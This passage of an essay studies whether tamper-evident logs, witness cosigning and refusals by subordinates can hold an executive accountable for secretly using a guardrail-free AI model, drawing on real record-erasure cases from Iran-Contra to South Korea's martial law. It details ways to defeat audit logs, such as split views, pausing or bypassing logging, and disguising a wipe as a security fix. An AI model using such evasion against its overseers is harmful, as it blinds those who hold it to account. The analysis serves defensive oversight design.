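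Suppose that on Wednesday an administrator deleted entry 2 and rebuilt the tree. Monday's root requires the old value of h1-2, and Friday's requires a new one. No single value fits both, so the owner can't produce the proof. The auditor learns that someone has rewritten the log, but not what the missing entry contained.

Companies have legitimate reasons to delete old logs, which gives an insider a ready excuse. Crosby and Wallach address this by letting people mark certain entries as important when they add them. Each hash in the tree then also covers a note of whether any entry beneath it is marked. An auditor can ask for all the marked entries and check that every branch the owner left out is unmarked. If the hypothetical company marked each use of the guardrail-free model, the executive couldn't pass off the removal of those entries as routine deletion.

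None of this works unless somebody asks for the proofs. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log nobody audits isn't tamper-evident, however good its design, and some public logs of website certificates have been neglected in this way. But auditors don't have to check everything. If each alteration had a one-in-ten chance of being detected, an insider who made twenty separate alterations would go undetected with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent.

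### Two versions of the same log

An owner who can't rewrite a log can still keep two logs. Suppose an engineer helps the executive use the guardrail-free model and asks for proof that the session is in the log. The company gives the engineer a signed root for a log that includes the session, and gives the outside auditor a signed root for another log that omits it. Both logs then grow normally, and every proof that the engineer or the auditor requests will be valid.

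Cryptographers call this a split view, or equivocation. The engineer and the auditor have to compare roots to expose it. They can then ask the company to prove that one log extends the other, and no such proof exists. They also have two incompatible statements, both signed by the company, which it would struggle to blame on a disk failure.

Crosby and Wallach therefore require people who add entries to pass the signed roots they receive to auditors immediately, because someone who was honest when adding an entry may later help the owner hide it. They also assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible. Alternatively, the owner can publish each root where everyone will see the same one, such as in a newspaper.

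In the example, the executive's best hope is that the engineer and the auditor never speak, which may be reasonable if the engineer reports to the executive and has signed a confidentiality agreement. The comparison could happen automatically, but only if the engineer's software sends its roots somewhere the company doesn't control.

### Statements that need many signatures

Comparing versions of a record afterwards can be too late, because someone may already have relied on the false one. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposes a protocol called CoSi that adds a check before recipients accept a statement, such as a new log root, a website certificate or a software update. They treat the statement as invalid unless enough witnesses have signed it along with its author.

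The author sends the proposed statement to a few witnesses, who pass it on to others. Each witness can check it, keep a copy and sign. As the signatures travel back along the same routes, the protocol combines them into one that is typically under 100 bytes long. It also records which witnesses were offline. The recipient's software checks the combined signature without contacting anyone, and rejects the statement if too few witnesses took part.

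Syta and colleagues collected signatures from over 8,000 witnesses in under two seconds, with simulated network delays between them, and tested the system with up to 33,000. Gathering individual signatures became impractical beyond about 256 participants.

Having many witnesses makes a split view very difficult. Suppose there are 3,001 witnesses and a log root needs 2,001 signatures. Two conflicting roots would need 4,002 signatures in total, so at least 1,001 witnesses would have to sign both. If no more than 1,000 are dishonest, at least one of those 1,001 is honest and will refuse to sign the second root. Syta and colleagues therefore say that a group of this size can withstand up to 1,000 colluding members.

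The method would also make it harder for the executive to have a secret version of the model signed. If the company's release signature were valid only when several hundred outside witnesses had also signed, the executive would have to reveal to them that a new version existed, and perhaps a fingerprint of its weights. Syta and colleagues expect this to deter attackers even when the witnesses check very little, because a stolen or misused signing key is much less useful to someone who needs secrecy.

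Witnesses can sign a false statement in good faith. They can easily check that log entries are in sequence, or that a company hasn't issued two different programs under the same version number, but they can't tell from a program's fingerprint whether a program labeled "evaluation build 7" is actually an evaluation build.

The executive can also get around the witnesses. In the basic version of CoSi, whoever writes the statements chooses the witness group, so a company could fill it with its own subsidiaries and suppliers. A three-of-five rule has the same weakness when all the key holders take orders from one person. The signature requirement also works only where the recipient's software enforces it. An outside customer can refuse a release that lacks enough signatures, but the company's own computers will run it if an administrator turns the check off.

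Signed records also depend on the signature method staying secure. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, but if the weaknesses affect a signature method used for logs, someone might be able to forge old signed roots. The copies that witnesses already hold would then be better evidence than the signatures. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's newer post-quantum standards, and both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027.

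### The tamper window

A computer usually holds the record of an event in memory before writing it to its log. An attacker who gains control during this delay, known as the tamper window, can remove the record before any outsider has a copy.

In *Sealing the Window*, Mishra and Sekar measured how long log records wait before they are safe from tampering. With two widely available Linux logging tools, auditd and Sysdig, the delay ranged from about 1 to 10 seconds on a busy machine. They then timed three known ways for an ordinary user to gain root access. These took between 8 and 15 milliseconds from launch to shutting down the logger, so an attacker could be in control long before the record of the break-in was safe. Mishra and Sekar's own system, WinSeal, quickly sends records to a remote server that accepts new entries but doesn't let the sender change old ones. It reduced the delay to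 between 0.7 and 5 milliseconds, with peaks below 10.

Nitro, a system by Zhao and colleagues, computes a tag for each event immediately, inside the core of the operating system, and then changes the secret key. An attacker can still delete the record while it waits in memory, but does not have the key needed to hide the deletion. The researchers staged two kinds of attack and repeated their experiments 20 times. Nitro detected the alteration in every case and correctly identified the entries that remained intact.

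In seven stress tests that overloaded a machine, an earlier tamper-evident system called QuickLog2 lost between 31 and 98 percent of its log data, while Nitro lost at most about 2 percent. No attacker caused these losses, but when a log often drops entries, an insider who deletes some can more believably blame an outage.

Both teams assume that the attacker starts without root access and has to seize it. Mishra and Sekar say that no feasible method protects anything on a machine from someone who already has root access. The chief executive's administrators have it before the log starts, so the teams' assumption doesn't hold for them. A short window still matters in the example because it gives them less time after the event to remove an entry before it reaches a server outside the company, where they can't take it back.

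### Leaving the entry or erasing it

Paccagnella and colleagues describe an attacker on a well-audited network as being in a "lose-lose" position. In their system, computers challenge one another at random to prove that their logs are intact. An attacker can either leave the evidence or erase it and fail the next challenge. In tests on a network of 100 machines, the system worked without much loss of speed. The attacker's dilemma is close to the first premise in the argument for safeguards that can be defeated.

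Mishra and Sekar suggest that an attacker may prefer leaving traces to altering the record, since nobody may ever notice the traces, while a check is certain to reveal an alteration. They regard this deterrent effect as the main benefit of tamper detection, because detection doesn't restore what the attacker erased. Investigators who find a gap know that something happened, but may have to assume the worst about everything on the machine.

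An executive might accept a gap in the record because an erased week of entries, though it looks bad, doesn't show a board or a court what the executive asked the model to do. Someone also has to be told that the challenge failed. In the design of Paccagnella and colleagues, the alert goes to the organisation's system administrator or security analyst, who in the hypothetical company works for the chief executive.

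### Acts that nobody logged

Cryptography can protect an entry once someone has written it, but it can't establish whether the entry is true. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious participant could insert "garbage", which the tree would preserve like any other entry. The executive could use the model through a junior employee's account, or label each session as a safety test. The false entries would still pass every check for alteration.

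Omission is a larger gap. Crosby and Wallach's design lets the person who adds an entry demand proof that it was included, which works well for a bank customer who wants a record of a payment. But the design relies on participants to behave correctly when they submit events, and here the participant is the executive the log is meant to restrain, who wants no record and won't ask for proof.

An auditor can detect some omissions if the log writes a numbered entry every minute to show that it is running and sends each one to the auditor. Pausing the log for a week would then leave 10,080 entries missing. Ma and Tsudik note that if logging ran at a fixed rate, the trusted machine could calculate how many entries there should be, but that most systems record events only as they happen and a fixed rate uses the machine less efficiently. Regular entries would let the auditor detect that the executive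 had the log paused before the first session.

Tamper evidence would not help if the executive leaves the log running and bypasses it. An administrator could copy the model to a computer that has no logging software, or change the software so that it ignores one account. Entries would still arrive every minute, the roots would match, and thousands of witnesses could sign them.

A log that nobody can secretly erase also gives insiders more reason to keep their acts out of it. With the invented figures for the five conditions, such a log raises the chance that the record survives from 0.7 to 1. Suppose that executives respond by going around the log more often, and the chance that anything records the act falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The chance of timely action is then

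0.6 × 1 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.13

which is about what it was before the company improved the log.

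## Cases where insiders erased their traces

Most organisations keep their records without hash chains or outside witnesses. If an insider tries to erase a record in one of them, its survival depends on ordinary things, such as a backup tape or an employee who refuses. The case for removable safeguards holds only if some evidence survives. Over the past forty years, several people with a great deal of authority have tried to erase all of it, and investigators have since worked out what happened to many of the records.

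### Deleted messages in the White House

In November 1986, Americans learned that the Reagan administration had secretly sold weapons to Iran. Some of the profits had gone to the Contras, Nicaraguan rebels whose military aid Congress had cut off. John Poindexter, the president's national security adviser, and Oliver North, a Marine officer on his staff, had run much of the operation. As investigators closed in, North shredded papers, and both men deleted messages from PROFS, the White House's internal mail system. Within about a week, Poindexter had deleted more than 5,000 messages and North more than 700.

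They needed no help, because users could delete their own messages. But the White House Communications Agency, the military unit that ran the system, regularly copied everything to tape in case of a breakdown. It normally reused old tapes, but its staff set aside the ones from November 1986, which still held most of the deleted messages. North later said that everyone had sincerely but wrongly believed a deleted message was gone forever.

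The Tower Commission, a review board appointed by Reagan, obtained the messages early in 1987 and quoted them heavily in its report that February. Congress and Lawrence Walsh, an independent prosecutor, used them afterwards.

The tapes were only weakly protected from Poindexter, who outranked almost everyone who handled them and could perhaps have had them wiped with a phone call. They seem to have survived because neither official thought of them. A designer can't count on that, because a chief executive who knows this story will ask about the backups first.

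Some of the paper documents had no backup. Poindexter told Congress that he had torn up one that Reagan signed in December 1985, which described an arms shipment as a straightforward exchange for American hostages. Investigators found an unsigned draft, so they knew roughly what the signed document contained.

A jury convicted North in 1989 on charges that included destroying documents, and another convicted Poindexter in 1990. A federal appeals court later threw out both verdicts because trial witnesses might have drawn on testimony the defendants had given Congress under a promise of immunity. Neither official went to prison, even though the evidence had survived, reached independent investigators and helped persuade both juries.

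### The CIA's interrogation tapes

In 2002, at a secret prison in Thailand, CIA officers filmed the interrogation of two suspected members of al-Qaeda, Abu Zubaydah and Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. Some of the footage showed waterboarding. Although White House lawyers had advised against it, Jose Rodriguez, the head of the agency's clandestine service, ordered officers in November 2005 to destroy all 92 videotapes, and nobody appears to have kept a copy.

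An internal CIA email from that month, which the agency released in 2010, gives Rodriguez's reasoning: "the heat from destroying is nothing compared to what it would be" if the tapes became public. Paccagnella and colleagues called the choice between leaving evidence and leaving a gap "lose-lose" for an attacker, but the two losses needn't be equal. Rodriguez expected people to find out about the gap and preferred that to their seeing the footage.

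In 2003, staff of the CIA's inspector general had watched the tapes and compared them with written logs and cables to headquarters that covered the same events. They counted 83 applications of the waterboard to Abu Zubaydah. They also found that 11 tapes were blank and that a 21-hour period, which included two waterboarding sessions, was missing. They could not have detected the missing hours without a second record of the same days. An auditor would also need a second record to notice that the chief executive in the running example had paused the usage log.

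The public learned of the destruction in December 2007, and the Senate Intelligence Committee had its staff read the cables in response. Their findings led to a much larger study, which drew on more than six million pages of CIA documents. The committee published a long summary in 2014. The destruction of the tapes therefore led to an inquiry that had not happened while they were in a safe. The cables were weaker evidence than the tapes in one respect, because the people who wrote them worked for the programme and chose what to include.

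Federal prosecutor John Durham investigated the destruction for almost three years. In November 2010, five years to the day after officers destroyed the tapes, the Justice Department announced that it would not bring charges over it. Rodriguez has said that agency lawyers confirmed beforehand that the head of the clandestine service had the authority to give the order and that no law forbade it. An engineer who wipes a server has usually broken a rule, but a senior official may have the authority to decide what the organisation keeps.

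### Deleted logs at the CIA

Joshua Schulte wrote hacking tools for the CIA and helped administer the servers that stored them. After Schulte feuded with a colleague, the agency revoked some of his administrator rights but overlooked one way in. On the evening of 20 April 2016, he rolled part of the system back to an earlier state in which his old rights still worked, and copied the backups of the whole archive. He then returned the system to its later state, which erased much of the system's record of the time in between, and deleted log files.

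The agency did not notice the theft for almost eleven months. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing documents from the archive as Vault 7, and the FBI started looking for the thief.

Forensic examiners found traces in places that Schulte hadn't cleaned. When a computer deletes a file, it usually marks the space as free, and the contents stay on the disk until something overwrites them. The free space on Schulte's work computer held fragments that showed commands from that evening. The examiners also found that someone had last opened one of the backup files during the same period. Both traces were side effects of how computers store files, not safeguards designed by the CIA, and a more careful insider could have removed them.

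Piecing such fragments together is harder than reading a log. The first jury to try Schulte, in 2020, could not agree on the main charges. A second jury convicted him in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, a sentence that also covered possession of child abuse images.

In 2017, a CIA task force that reviewed the theft found that the network lacked user monitoring and a strong audit system. It added that if the thief had handed the files to a foreign state without publishing them, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

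### Two cases of sabotage

Daniel Rhyne was a core infrastructure engineer at an industrial company in New Jersey. In November 2023, the company's administrators found that someone had deleted their accounts and reset hundreds of passwords. Employees then received an email claiming that the backups were gone too and threatening to shut down 40 servers a day unless the company paid. According to the criminal complaint, Rhyne worked from a hidden virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) on the company's network and used it to look up how to clear Windows logs. Investigators connected the machine to Rhyne's account and laptop. Townsend (2026), in *Insider Cyber Extortion Plot Against Industrial Firm Lands Engineer in Prison*, reported that he was sentenced to 32 months in federal prison for the scheme, which had demanded 20 bitcoin.

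Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers, worked for a contractor that hosted data for US government agencies. The contractor fired both on 18 February 2025. Prosecutors charged them that December and allege that Muneeb Akhter deleted about 96 databases shortly after the firing. According to the indictment, a minute after he deleted a Department of Homeland Security database, he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs.

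In both cases, the insiders' research into how to hide the act left its own record. But Rhyne held an ordinary job and the Akhters had just lost theirs, so none of them had the authority to stop the investigation.

### South Korea's secure phones

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea could erase his traces, at least for a while. He declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and lifted it within hours. Investigators wanted to know whom he and the commanders involved had been calling.

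Senior officials used secure phones, encrypted handsets that the Presidential Security Service issues and manages. *Police Withdraw After Over 7 Hours Standoff with Presidential Security Service*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports that the phones run software to block tapping and call recording, and that their data is stored on the service's own server. The head of the national police had called Yoon six times on one of these phones that day. The service also guards the president, and Yoon commanded it. No outsider seems to have held a copy of the records.

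#### The order to delete the commanders' logs

Within days, someone asked Kim Dae-gyeong, the head of the service's support headquarters, to delete the secure-phone records of three military commanders. The three had led the Capital Defense Command, the Special Warfare Command and the Defense Counterintelligence Command, the military's security agency.

The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Said, 'Can't We Just Fire a Gun Once to Prevent Arrest'* reports Kim's later testimony about this at Yoon's trial. On 6 December a secretary told Kim that Park Jong-jun, the service's chief, wanted the call logs deleted, along with the records of who had received which phone. Kim asked whether this came from the president, and Park replied, "How did you know?" Kim warned of legal problems, and Park offered to take responsibility. Kim judged the order illegal, thought deleting such material could amount to destroying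 evidence, and did not delete the records.

In other accounts, the intermediary was Park's deputy, Kim Seong-hoon, whom prosecutors charged with passing on Yoon's order. The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Says "What Is Kim Keonhee?... You Should Call Her 'First Lady'* reports that the deputy told the court about two calls from Yoon on 7 December. Yoon asked how often the server deleted its records, and the deputy answered that it did so every two days. Yoon also asked whether they should just leave the phones of people under investigation as they were, and said, "We need to take action." The deputy then told the support chief to take security measures, but denied that this meant deletion. Yoon told the same court that nobody had deleted anything and that the service kept call logs for a considerable time.

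Park's role is less clear. Financial News' *Former PSS chief Park Jong-jun acquitted in first trial* (2026) reports that a court that tried Park in May 2026 over a different deletion credited Park with not cooperating when the deputy wanted the commanders' data erased. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Park Jongjun, Former Presidential Security Chief, Acquitted in First Trial*, the court held that Park in effect refused an instruction from Yoon by answering that the information would delete itself. That doesn't fit easily with the support chief's testimony, and it is a weak refusal, since someone who wanted the records gone might give the same answer. The accounts disagree about who passed the order down, but in none of them did the support chief carry it out.

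The order still led to convictions. In April 2026 an appeals court upheld the guilty verdict on it and raised Yoon's total sentence from five years to seven, as Jung (2026) reported in *Appeals court raises Yoon's term to 7 years*. The Supreme Court upheld the seven-year sentence on 9 July. The Korea Times' *Supreme Court upholds 7-year prison term for ex-President Yoon* (2026) describes the charge over the order more mildly, as restricting access to a former commander's call records. The sentence also covers other offences, including blocking Yoon's own arrest and leaving ministers out of a cabinet meeting, so it is not possible to tell how much of it is for the phone records.

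On the same day, a lower court sentenced the deputy chief to five years in prison and Park to four, mainly for obstructing the arrest. Choi (2026), in *'Blocking the Arrest of Yoon Suk-yeol' Presidential Security Service executives*, lists the deletion order among the charges against the deputy. The court cleared only one defendant, a more junior official, of any charge, so the deputy's conviction appears to cover the deletion order. An appeals court reduced Park's sentence to three years in October, partly because Park had admitted responsibility, according to Seoul Shinmun's *'尹 체포방해' 박종준 전 경호처장 항소심서 징역 4년→3년 감형* (2026).

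#### Five months to reach the server

Investigators still had to obtain the records. On 17 December 2024 the police arrived at the presidential office with a warrant for the national police chief's call records, waited for nearly eight hours and left without the records. The Presidential Security Service, which had already turned investigators away on 11 December, relied on two articles of the Criminal Procedure Act that gave the organisation under investigation a say over the evidence. Article 110 requires the consent of the person in charge before anyone searches a place that holds military secrets. Article 111 requires an agency's consent before anyone seizes its official secrets.

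The police resorted to a letter asking the service to preserve the data. In The Asia Business Daily's *Police: "Official Letter Sent to President's Office*, an officer summed up the letter as "these records must not be deleted".

The police tried again on 16 April 2025, twelve days after the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office. The service refused again, but this time it agreed to hand over records voluntarily, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Begin Voluntary Submission of Secure Phone Server Records*. Forensic work ran from 30 April to 22 May. It recovered most of the server records that the system had automatically deleted every two days, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Secure Encrypted Phone Server Records Related to 'Yoon Arrest Prevention'*. By 29 May the police had call records going back to March 2024.

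For much of the time between the first search and the handover, people who later faced charges over deletions controlled the server. Park ran the service until he resigned on 10 January, and the deputy then became acting chief, as The Asia Business Daily's *Police Re-Summon Former Security Deputy Director Sunghoon Kim After Election* notes. Either could have asked a more obliging employee to wipe the disks. They may have thought this too dangerous because of the letter and the publicity. They may also have thought the data was already gone, since the deputy had told Yoon that the server cleared itself every two days. North had made a similar mistake in believing that the delete button permanently erased his messages.

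The two-day cycle makes it unclear whether the support chief's refusal preserved any records. Those from the night of 3 December should have been due for automatic deletion by about the time anyone asked for them to be deleted. If a manual deletion would have worked the same way, forensic examiners might have recovered those records too, but if it would have overwritten the disk, the refusal saved them. Either way, the refusal gave prosecutors a witness who could describe the deletion order, which no call log contained.

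#### Three phones wiped on 6 December

While analysing the server, the police found signs that someone had remotely erased the user information on three secure phones on 6 December. The phones belonged to Yoon, Seoul police head Kim Bong-sik, and Hong Jang-won, the second-in-command of the National Intelligence Service. In The Asia Business Daily's *Police Complete Acquisition of Secure Phone Server in Insurrection Case*, an investigator compares the effect to a factory reset and says that whoever did it had gone in through the same server.

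Hong, an important witness, had told the agency's director, Cho Tae-yong, about Yoon's instruction to arrest politicians. Park telephoned Cho on the afternoon of 6 December. The Asia Business Daily's *Special Prosecutor Indicts Former Security Chief Park Jongjun Without Detention* gives the prosecution's account of the call. Part of the screen of Hong's phone had become public through the National Assembly, and Park asked whether Cho could get the phone back. Cho answered that nobody could find Hong. Park said this made it a security incident and that the service would log the phone out remotely to keep the call records from being exposed. Cho agreed.

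Two courts disagreed about whether this was a cover-up or a security measure. In May 2026 the trial court acquitted Park of destroying evidence. A user ID had leaked and staff had proposed deleting the accounts, which the judges thought was the most effective measure the service had considered. They would not infer a guilty purpose from hindsight. They also reasoned that someone trying to destroy evidence would have wiped other phones too, such as the national police chief's.

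On 14 October the Seoul High Court overturned Park's acquittal and sentenced him to a year in prison. Lee Chang-hoon (2026) reports the court's reasons in *'비화폰 증거인멸' 박종준 전 경호처장 2심서 징역 1년...1심 무죄 파기*. A manager in the support headquarters had seen the results of a staff test and told Park that the procedure would erase data, so Park could not plead ignorance. Park also knew, or could have guessed, that the phones had carried calls about martial law. The judges held that Cho had supplied the pretext by treating Hong's disappearance as a fact, and that Park and Cho had acted together. The sentence was well below the three years that prosecutors wanted, because Park did not seem to have led the deletion and had served in public office for about thirty years. The prosecutors had put most weight on the timing. In their closing argument, which Choi Yong-rak (2026) reported in *계엄 사흘 뒤 '비화폰 정보 삭제'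 박종준 전 경호처장, 항소심 징역 1년*, they said that the evidence that most needed preserving had disappeared at the most critical time.

In August, a different panel of the Seoul High Court had already sentenced Cho to two and a half years, a year more than at the first trial. NewsTomato's *'국회에서 위증 혐의' 조태용…항소심서 '징역 2년6개월'* (2026) attributes the increase to a new finding that Cho had lied about Hong's report on the planned arrests. The charges in that case also included destroying evidence.

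In the Korean case, the call histories and other data on three handsets are gone, and the police recovered most of the automatically deleted server records but not all of them. The phones were built to prevent call recording, so there was probably never any audio to recover. Despite these losses, the High Court could establish that the Seoul police chief had spoken to Yoon and the defence minister on a secure phone around the time of the declaration.

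### A copy out of reach and a subordinate who refuses

The White House messages survived on a second set of tapes, while the Korean commanders' logs survived at least in part because an official declined to touch them. In both cases an insider wanted the records gone and they survived, but a second copy and an official's refusal fail as safeguards in different circumstances.

A copy protects a record however many orders an insider gives, as long as its custodian doesn't have to obey them. The Korean server held a second copy of what was on the phones, but it gave no such protection because it belonged to the president's own bodyguard. A refusal works even when every copy is inside the organisation. Under a k-of-n rule, it reduces c, the number of key holders the insider can count on to obey. But the insider can then try somebody else or replace the person who refused, and neither would help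 with a tape that has already left the building.

A refusal is also possible only when the insider needs someone else's help. North, Poindexter and Schulte did their own deleting. Rodriguez needed other people's help, and they carried out the order.

Employees can refuse only what they recognise as wrong. According to the trial court in Park's case, the head of the support headquarters was among the officials who reviewed and recommended deleting the accounts on the three phones. The same office refused to remove the commanders' call logs. That order came from a president under investigation, whereas deleting the accounts looked like a response to a leaked user ID. An executive who wants a log wiped is therefore more likely to succeed by describing the wipe as a security fix, and the more convincing the description, the less the employee's conscience matters. An outside copy of the log works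 equally well whatever reason the insider gives.

A person who refuses to erase records can testify about the request, which a copy of the records rarely reveals. The call logs could show that a commander spoke to the president, but only the support chief could tell a court that someone had asked for the logs to disappear and had offered to take responsibility. Such testimony becomes scarcer if AI systems take over managing logs and simply do as they are told.

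### What the known cases can show

The table sets the cases side by side.

| Case | What the insider controlled | What the insider erased | What survived | Who obtained it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House messages, 1986 | Their own mailboxes and papers | Over 5,700 messages, and paper documents | Most messages, on backup tapes | A presidential review board, Congress, a prosecutor | Two convictions, both overturned |
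| CIA videotapes, 2005 | The only known copies | All 92 tapes | Cables, logs and an inspector's notes | The Senate | A major inquiry, but no charges over the tapes |
| Schulte, 2016 | Administrator access | Log files and part of the system's history | Fragments on a work computer, and a file's access time | The FBI | 40 years, partly for other crimes |
| Rhyne, 2023 | Administrator access | Administrator accounts | Traces on a hidden machine and a laptop | Federal investigators | 32 months |
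| Akhter brothers, 2025 | Access that outlasted their jobs (alleged) | About 96 databases (alleged) | The question to an AI tool | Federal investigators | Federal charges |
| Korean commanders' logs, 2024 | The service that held the server | Nothing, because an official refused | Most call records | Police, after five months | Seven years for Yoon, partly for other crimes |
| Three Korean phones, 2024 | Remote control of the phones | Data on all three | Signs of the deletion, on the server | Police, after five months | One year for Park, after an acquittal |

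Something useful survived in every row of the table, but the table can include only erasures that left a trace or that someone talked about. Even a careful reading of these cases therefore can't show how often insiders succeed. Suppose that insiders in one country attempt ten erasures and seven come to light, while insiders in another attempt a thousand and seven come to light. A researcher would compile the same table in both countries, although insiders got away with it 30 percent of the time in the first and more than 99 percent of the time in the second.

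The sample is also skewed because, in nearly every case, investigators were already looking for something or soon had reason to. Newspapers had reported the arms sales before North began shredding documents, and Yoon had declared martial law on television. WikiLeaks published what Schulte stole, and Rhyne wrote to the victims. The CIA tapes came closest to disappearing quietly, but even there many officials and lawyers knew they had existed. A chief executive who spends a week with a guardrail-free model and then erases the sessions leaves no missing database or ransom note to prompt an investigation, so the table probably makes that kind of erasure look riskier than it is.

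The cases also leave out insiders who thought about the backups and gave up. These are the successes we would expect if the argument for removable safeguards is right, but they leave even less evidence than a perfect erasure does. The cases therefore can't be used to measure how often safeguards deter insiders or how often traces survive.

A single case can disprove a general claim, and these cases disprove some. Authority over an organisation doesn't guarantee control of every trace, since a president and a national security adviser both failed to get it. Surviving evidence doesn't guarantee a penalty either. The cases also suggest where to look for weak points. Except for the White House backups, most of the evidence that survived owed little to any plan for preserving records. It survived because deletion left fragments on a disk, a second office had described the same events, or one official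 balked. An insider who learns from these cases can erase the fragments too.

To measure how often erasures are caught, a company has to create a known number of them. It could hire testers to remove entries from its logs without telling the auditor, then count how many the auditor reports. If the auditor reported fifteen of twenty planted deletions, the company would learn more about its own logs than it could from any collection of scandals. The test would not cover a refusal to let investigators in, which was the tactic that worked longest for the people in charge of the server in Seoul.

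## Forcing the insider to act openly, and the time left to respond

The police in Seoul spent five months trying to obtain the secure-phone records, but they didn't need them to know that Yoon had declared martial law, because he had announced it on television. People learn of an overt act like this without looking for it, while a log entry may go unread for years.

Safeguards can push an insider to act openly by blocking the ways to act secretly. Suppose the hypothetical AI company kept its guardrail-free model in a building where the outside auditor's staff worked every day. To use the model without a record, the chief executive would have to send them home. The executive could still do this, but everyone in the building would notice.

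An insider who acts openly can no longer deny what is going on. *From Decree to Defeat* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports that three months before martial law, the South Korean defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, told a confirmation hearing that accusations about such a plan were propaganda. Nobody could repeat that denial after the broadcast declaring martial law.

Acting openly also usually requires giving orders that others may refuse. An administrator might pause a log without asking why, but if the executive tells a security guard to lock out the auditors, the guard can see what the order means.

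The remaining effect is that opponents learn that other opponents also know the facts. This added knowledge can determine whether anyone resists.

### Groups that can resist only together

The political scientist Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem in which a ruler can defeat any one group that resists alone, but not all of them together. Leeson and Suarez (2016), in *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta*, explain that each group's willingness to rebel therefore depends on what it expects the others to do, so a ruler who knows that no group expects support can break promises safely.

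Suppose, with invented figures, that a ruler's broken promise costs each of two groups 3 units. Resisting costs a group 1 unit and succeeds only if both groups resist. One group's results are then:

| | The other group resists | The other group stays quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | −1 | −4 |
| Stay quiet | −3 | −3 |

If p is the chance that the other group resists, resisting is better when

−p − 4(1 − p) > −3, which is the same as p > 1/3.

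A group that estimates p at 0.3 stays quiet, and one that estimates it at 0.4 resists, even if both are equally angry and equally sure of what the ruler did. More proof of the ruler's guilt wouldn't change the quiet group's decision, because it needs a reason to expect that others will resist too.

A ruler can make this harder by wronging only one group. The other group would then lose 1 unit by rebelling to protect somebody else, which makes sense only if it expects to be next. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon, 2006) describes Weingast's solution, in which the two groups agree to rebel together if the ruler violates the rights of either.

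Leeson and Suarez argue that such an agreement needs clear, public limits, so that a violation becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. They argue that the ruler and every group whose help a rebellion needs must also gain something from the agreement. King John disregarded the original Magna Carta of 1215 within 90 days. The reissued versions, ending with the charter of 1225, lasted, and Leeson and Suarez attribute this partly to their meeting conditions that the original had not. This is one case from the thirteenth century, and they don't claim to explain the charter's survival completely.

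Fearon shows how a ruler can exploit citizens when their knowledge stays private. In his model, citizens can remove the ruler if enough of them protest, but each sees only his or her own treatment, and nobody notices small protests. The only stable outcome is that the ruler takes everything and no citizen acts, although each knows that the ruler has robbed him or her.

Elections solve this problem for Fearon's citizens, partly because they fall on known dates. If a ruler suspends an election or blatantly rigs it, everybody sees this at the same time and can treat it as the signal to protest. An AI company could similarly have its outside auditor publish a short statement on the first of every month confirming full access. If an executive locked the auditor out, the next statement would not appear. Employees, customers and regulators would notice on the same day, and each would know that the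 others had noticed.

### Coups as a contest over expectations

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) applies similar reasoning to soldiers. Singh studied coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000 and spent hundreds of hours interviewing people about seven of them, all in Ghana. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* summarises the book's conclusion that each officer wants to do what the other officers are doing, so a coup is not decided by strength, like a battle, or by popularity, like an election.

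Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019) excerpts an interview in which Singh says that officers mainly want to avoid a civil war. A plotter therefore has to convince each officer that the coup will succeed and that all the others expect it to. A broadcast can do this because everyone hears it together. By contrast, Singh points to Juan Guaidó, the Venezuelan opposition leader, who used Twitter in 2019 to call on the military to rise up. A commander who read the tweet did not know how many other commanders had seen it.

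But common knowledge can help the insider too, which is why Singh's plotters announce that they have already won. An executive who tells the whole company that the board has approved the removal of the auditors makes the same kind of announcement. Whether an overt act unites the opposition or discourages it depends a good deal on who speaks next. Singh told GZERO Media, in *Why Juan Guaidó's "Coup" Failed*, that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, looked weak because he took 12 hours to appear on television.

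The historian Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, accepts the general theory but thinks Singh dismisses ideology and civilians too quickly. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In Japan in 1936, some undecided officers seemed ready to join a rebellion until the emperor, whom they regarded as divine, ordered the army to crush it. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a television station and broadcast to the nation, but it is now much harder to keep the other side from being heard. President Erdoğan answered through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the tanks.

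### The night of 3 December 2024

Yoon declared martial law at 22:27, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*. The decree banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's, and put the media under military control. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* adds that Yoon himself told special forces to stop the Assembly from voting and that the plan included arresting the leaders of both main parties.

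Yoon had to consult the cabinet, but this internal check had already failed to stop the declaration. He called only 11 members to his office shortly before the broadcast, and nine others got no invitation or heard too late. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reported later testimony from several of the 11 that he had informed them of the decision without asking for their views.

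Once the declaration was public, people outside the cabinet could respond. The law lets a majority of the Assembly, 151 of its 300 members, end martial law. A lawmaker who reached the chamber alone could do nothing, so each had to believe that many others were coming. The television announcement had reached them all at once, and the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, then livestreamed his rush to the building and called on citizens to defend it. Lawmakers climbed fences to get in. At 1:02 a.m. they voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and at 4:30 Yoon and the cabinet formally lifted it, according to The Politic's *A Six-Hour Coup*. The vote came two hours and 35 minutes after the declaration.

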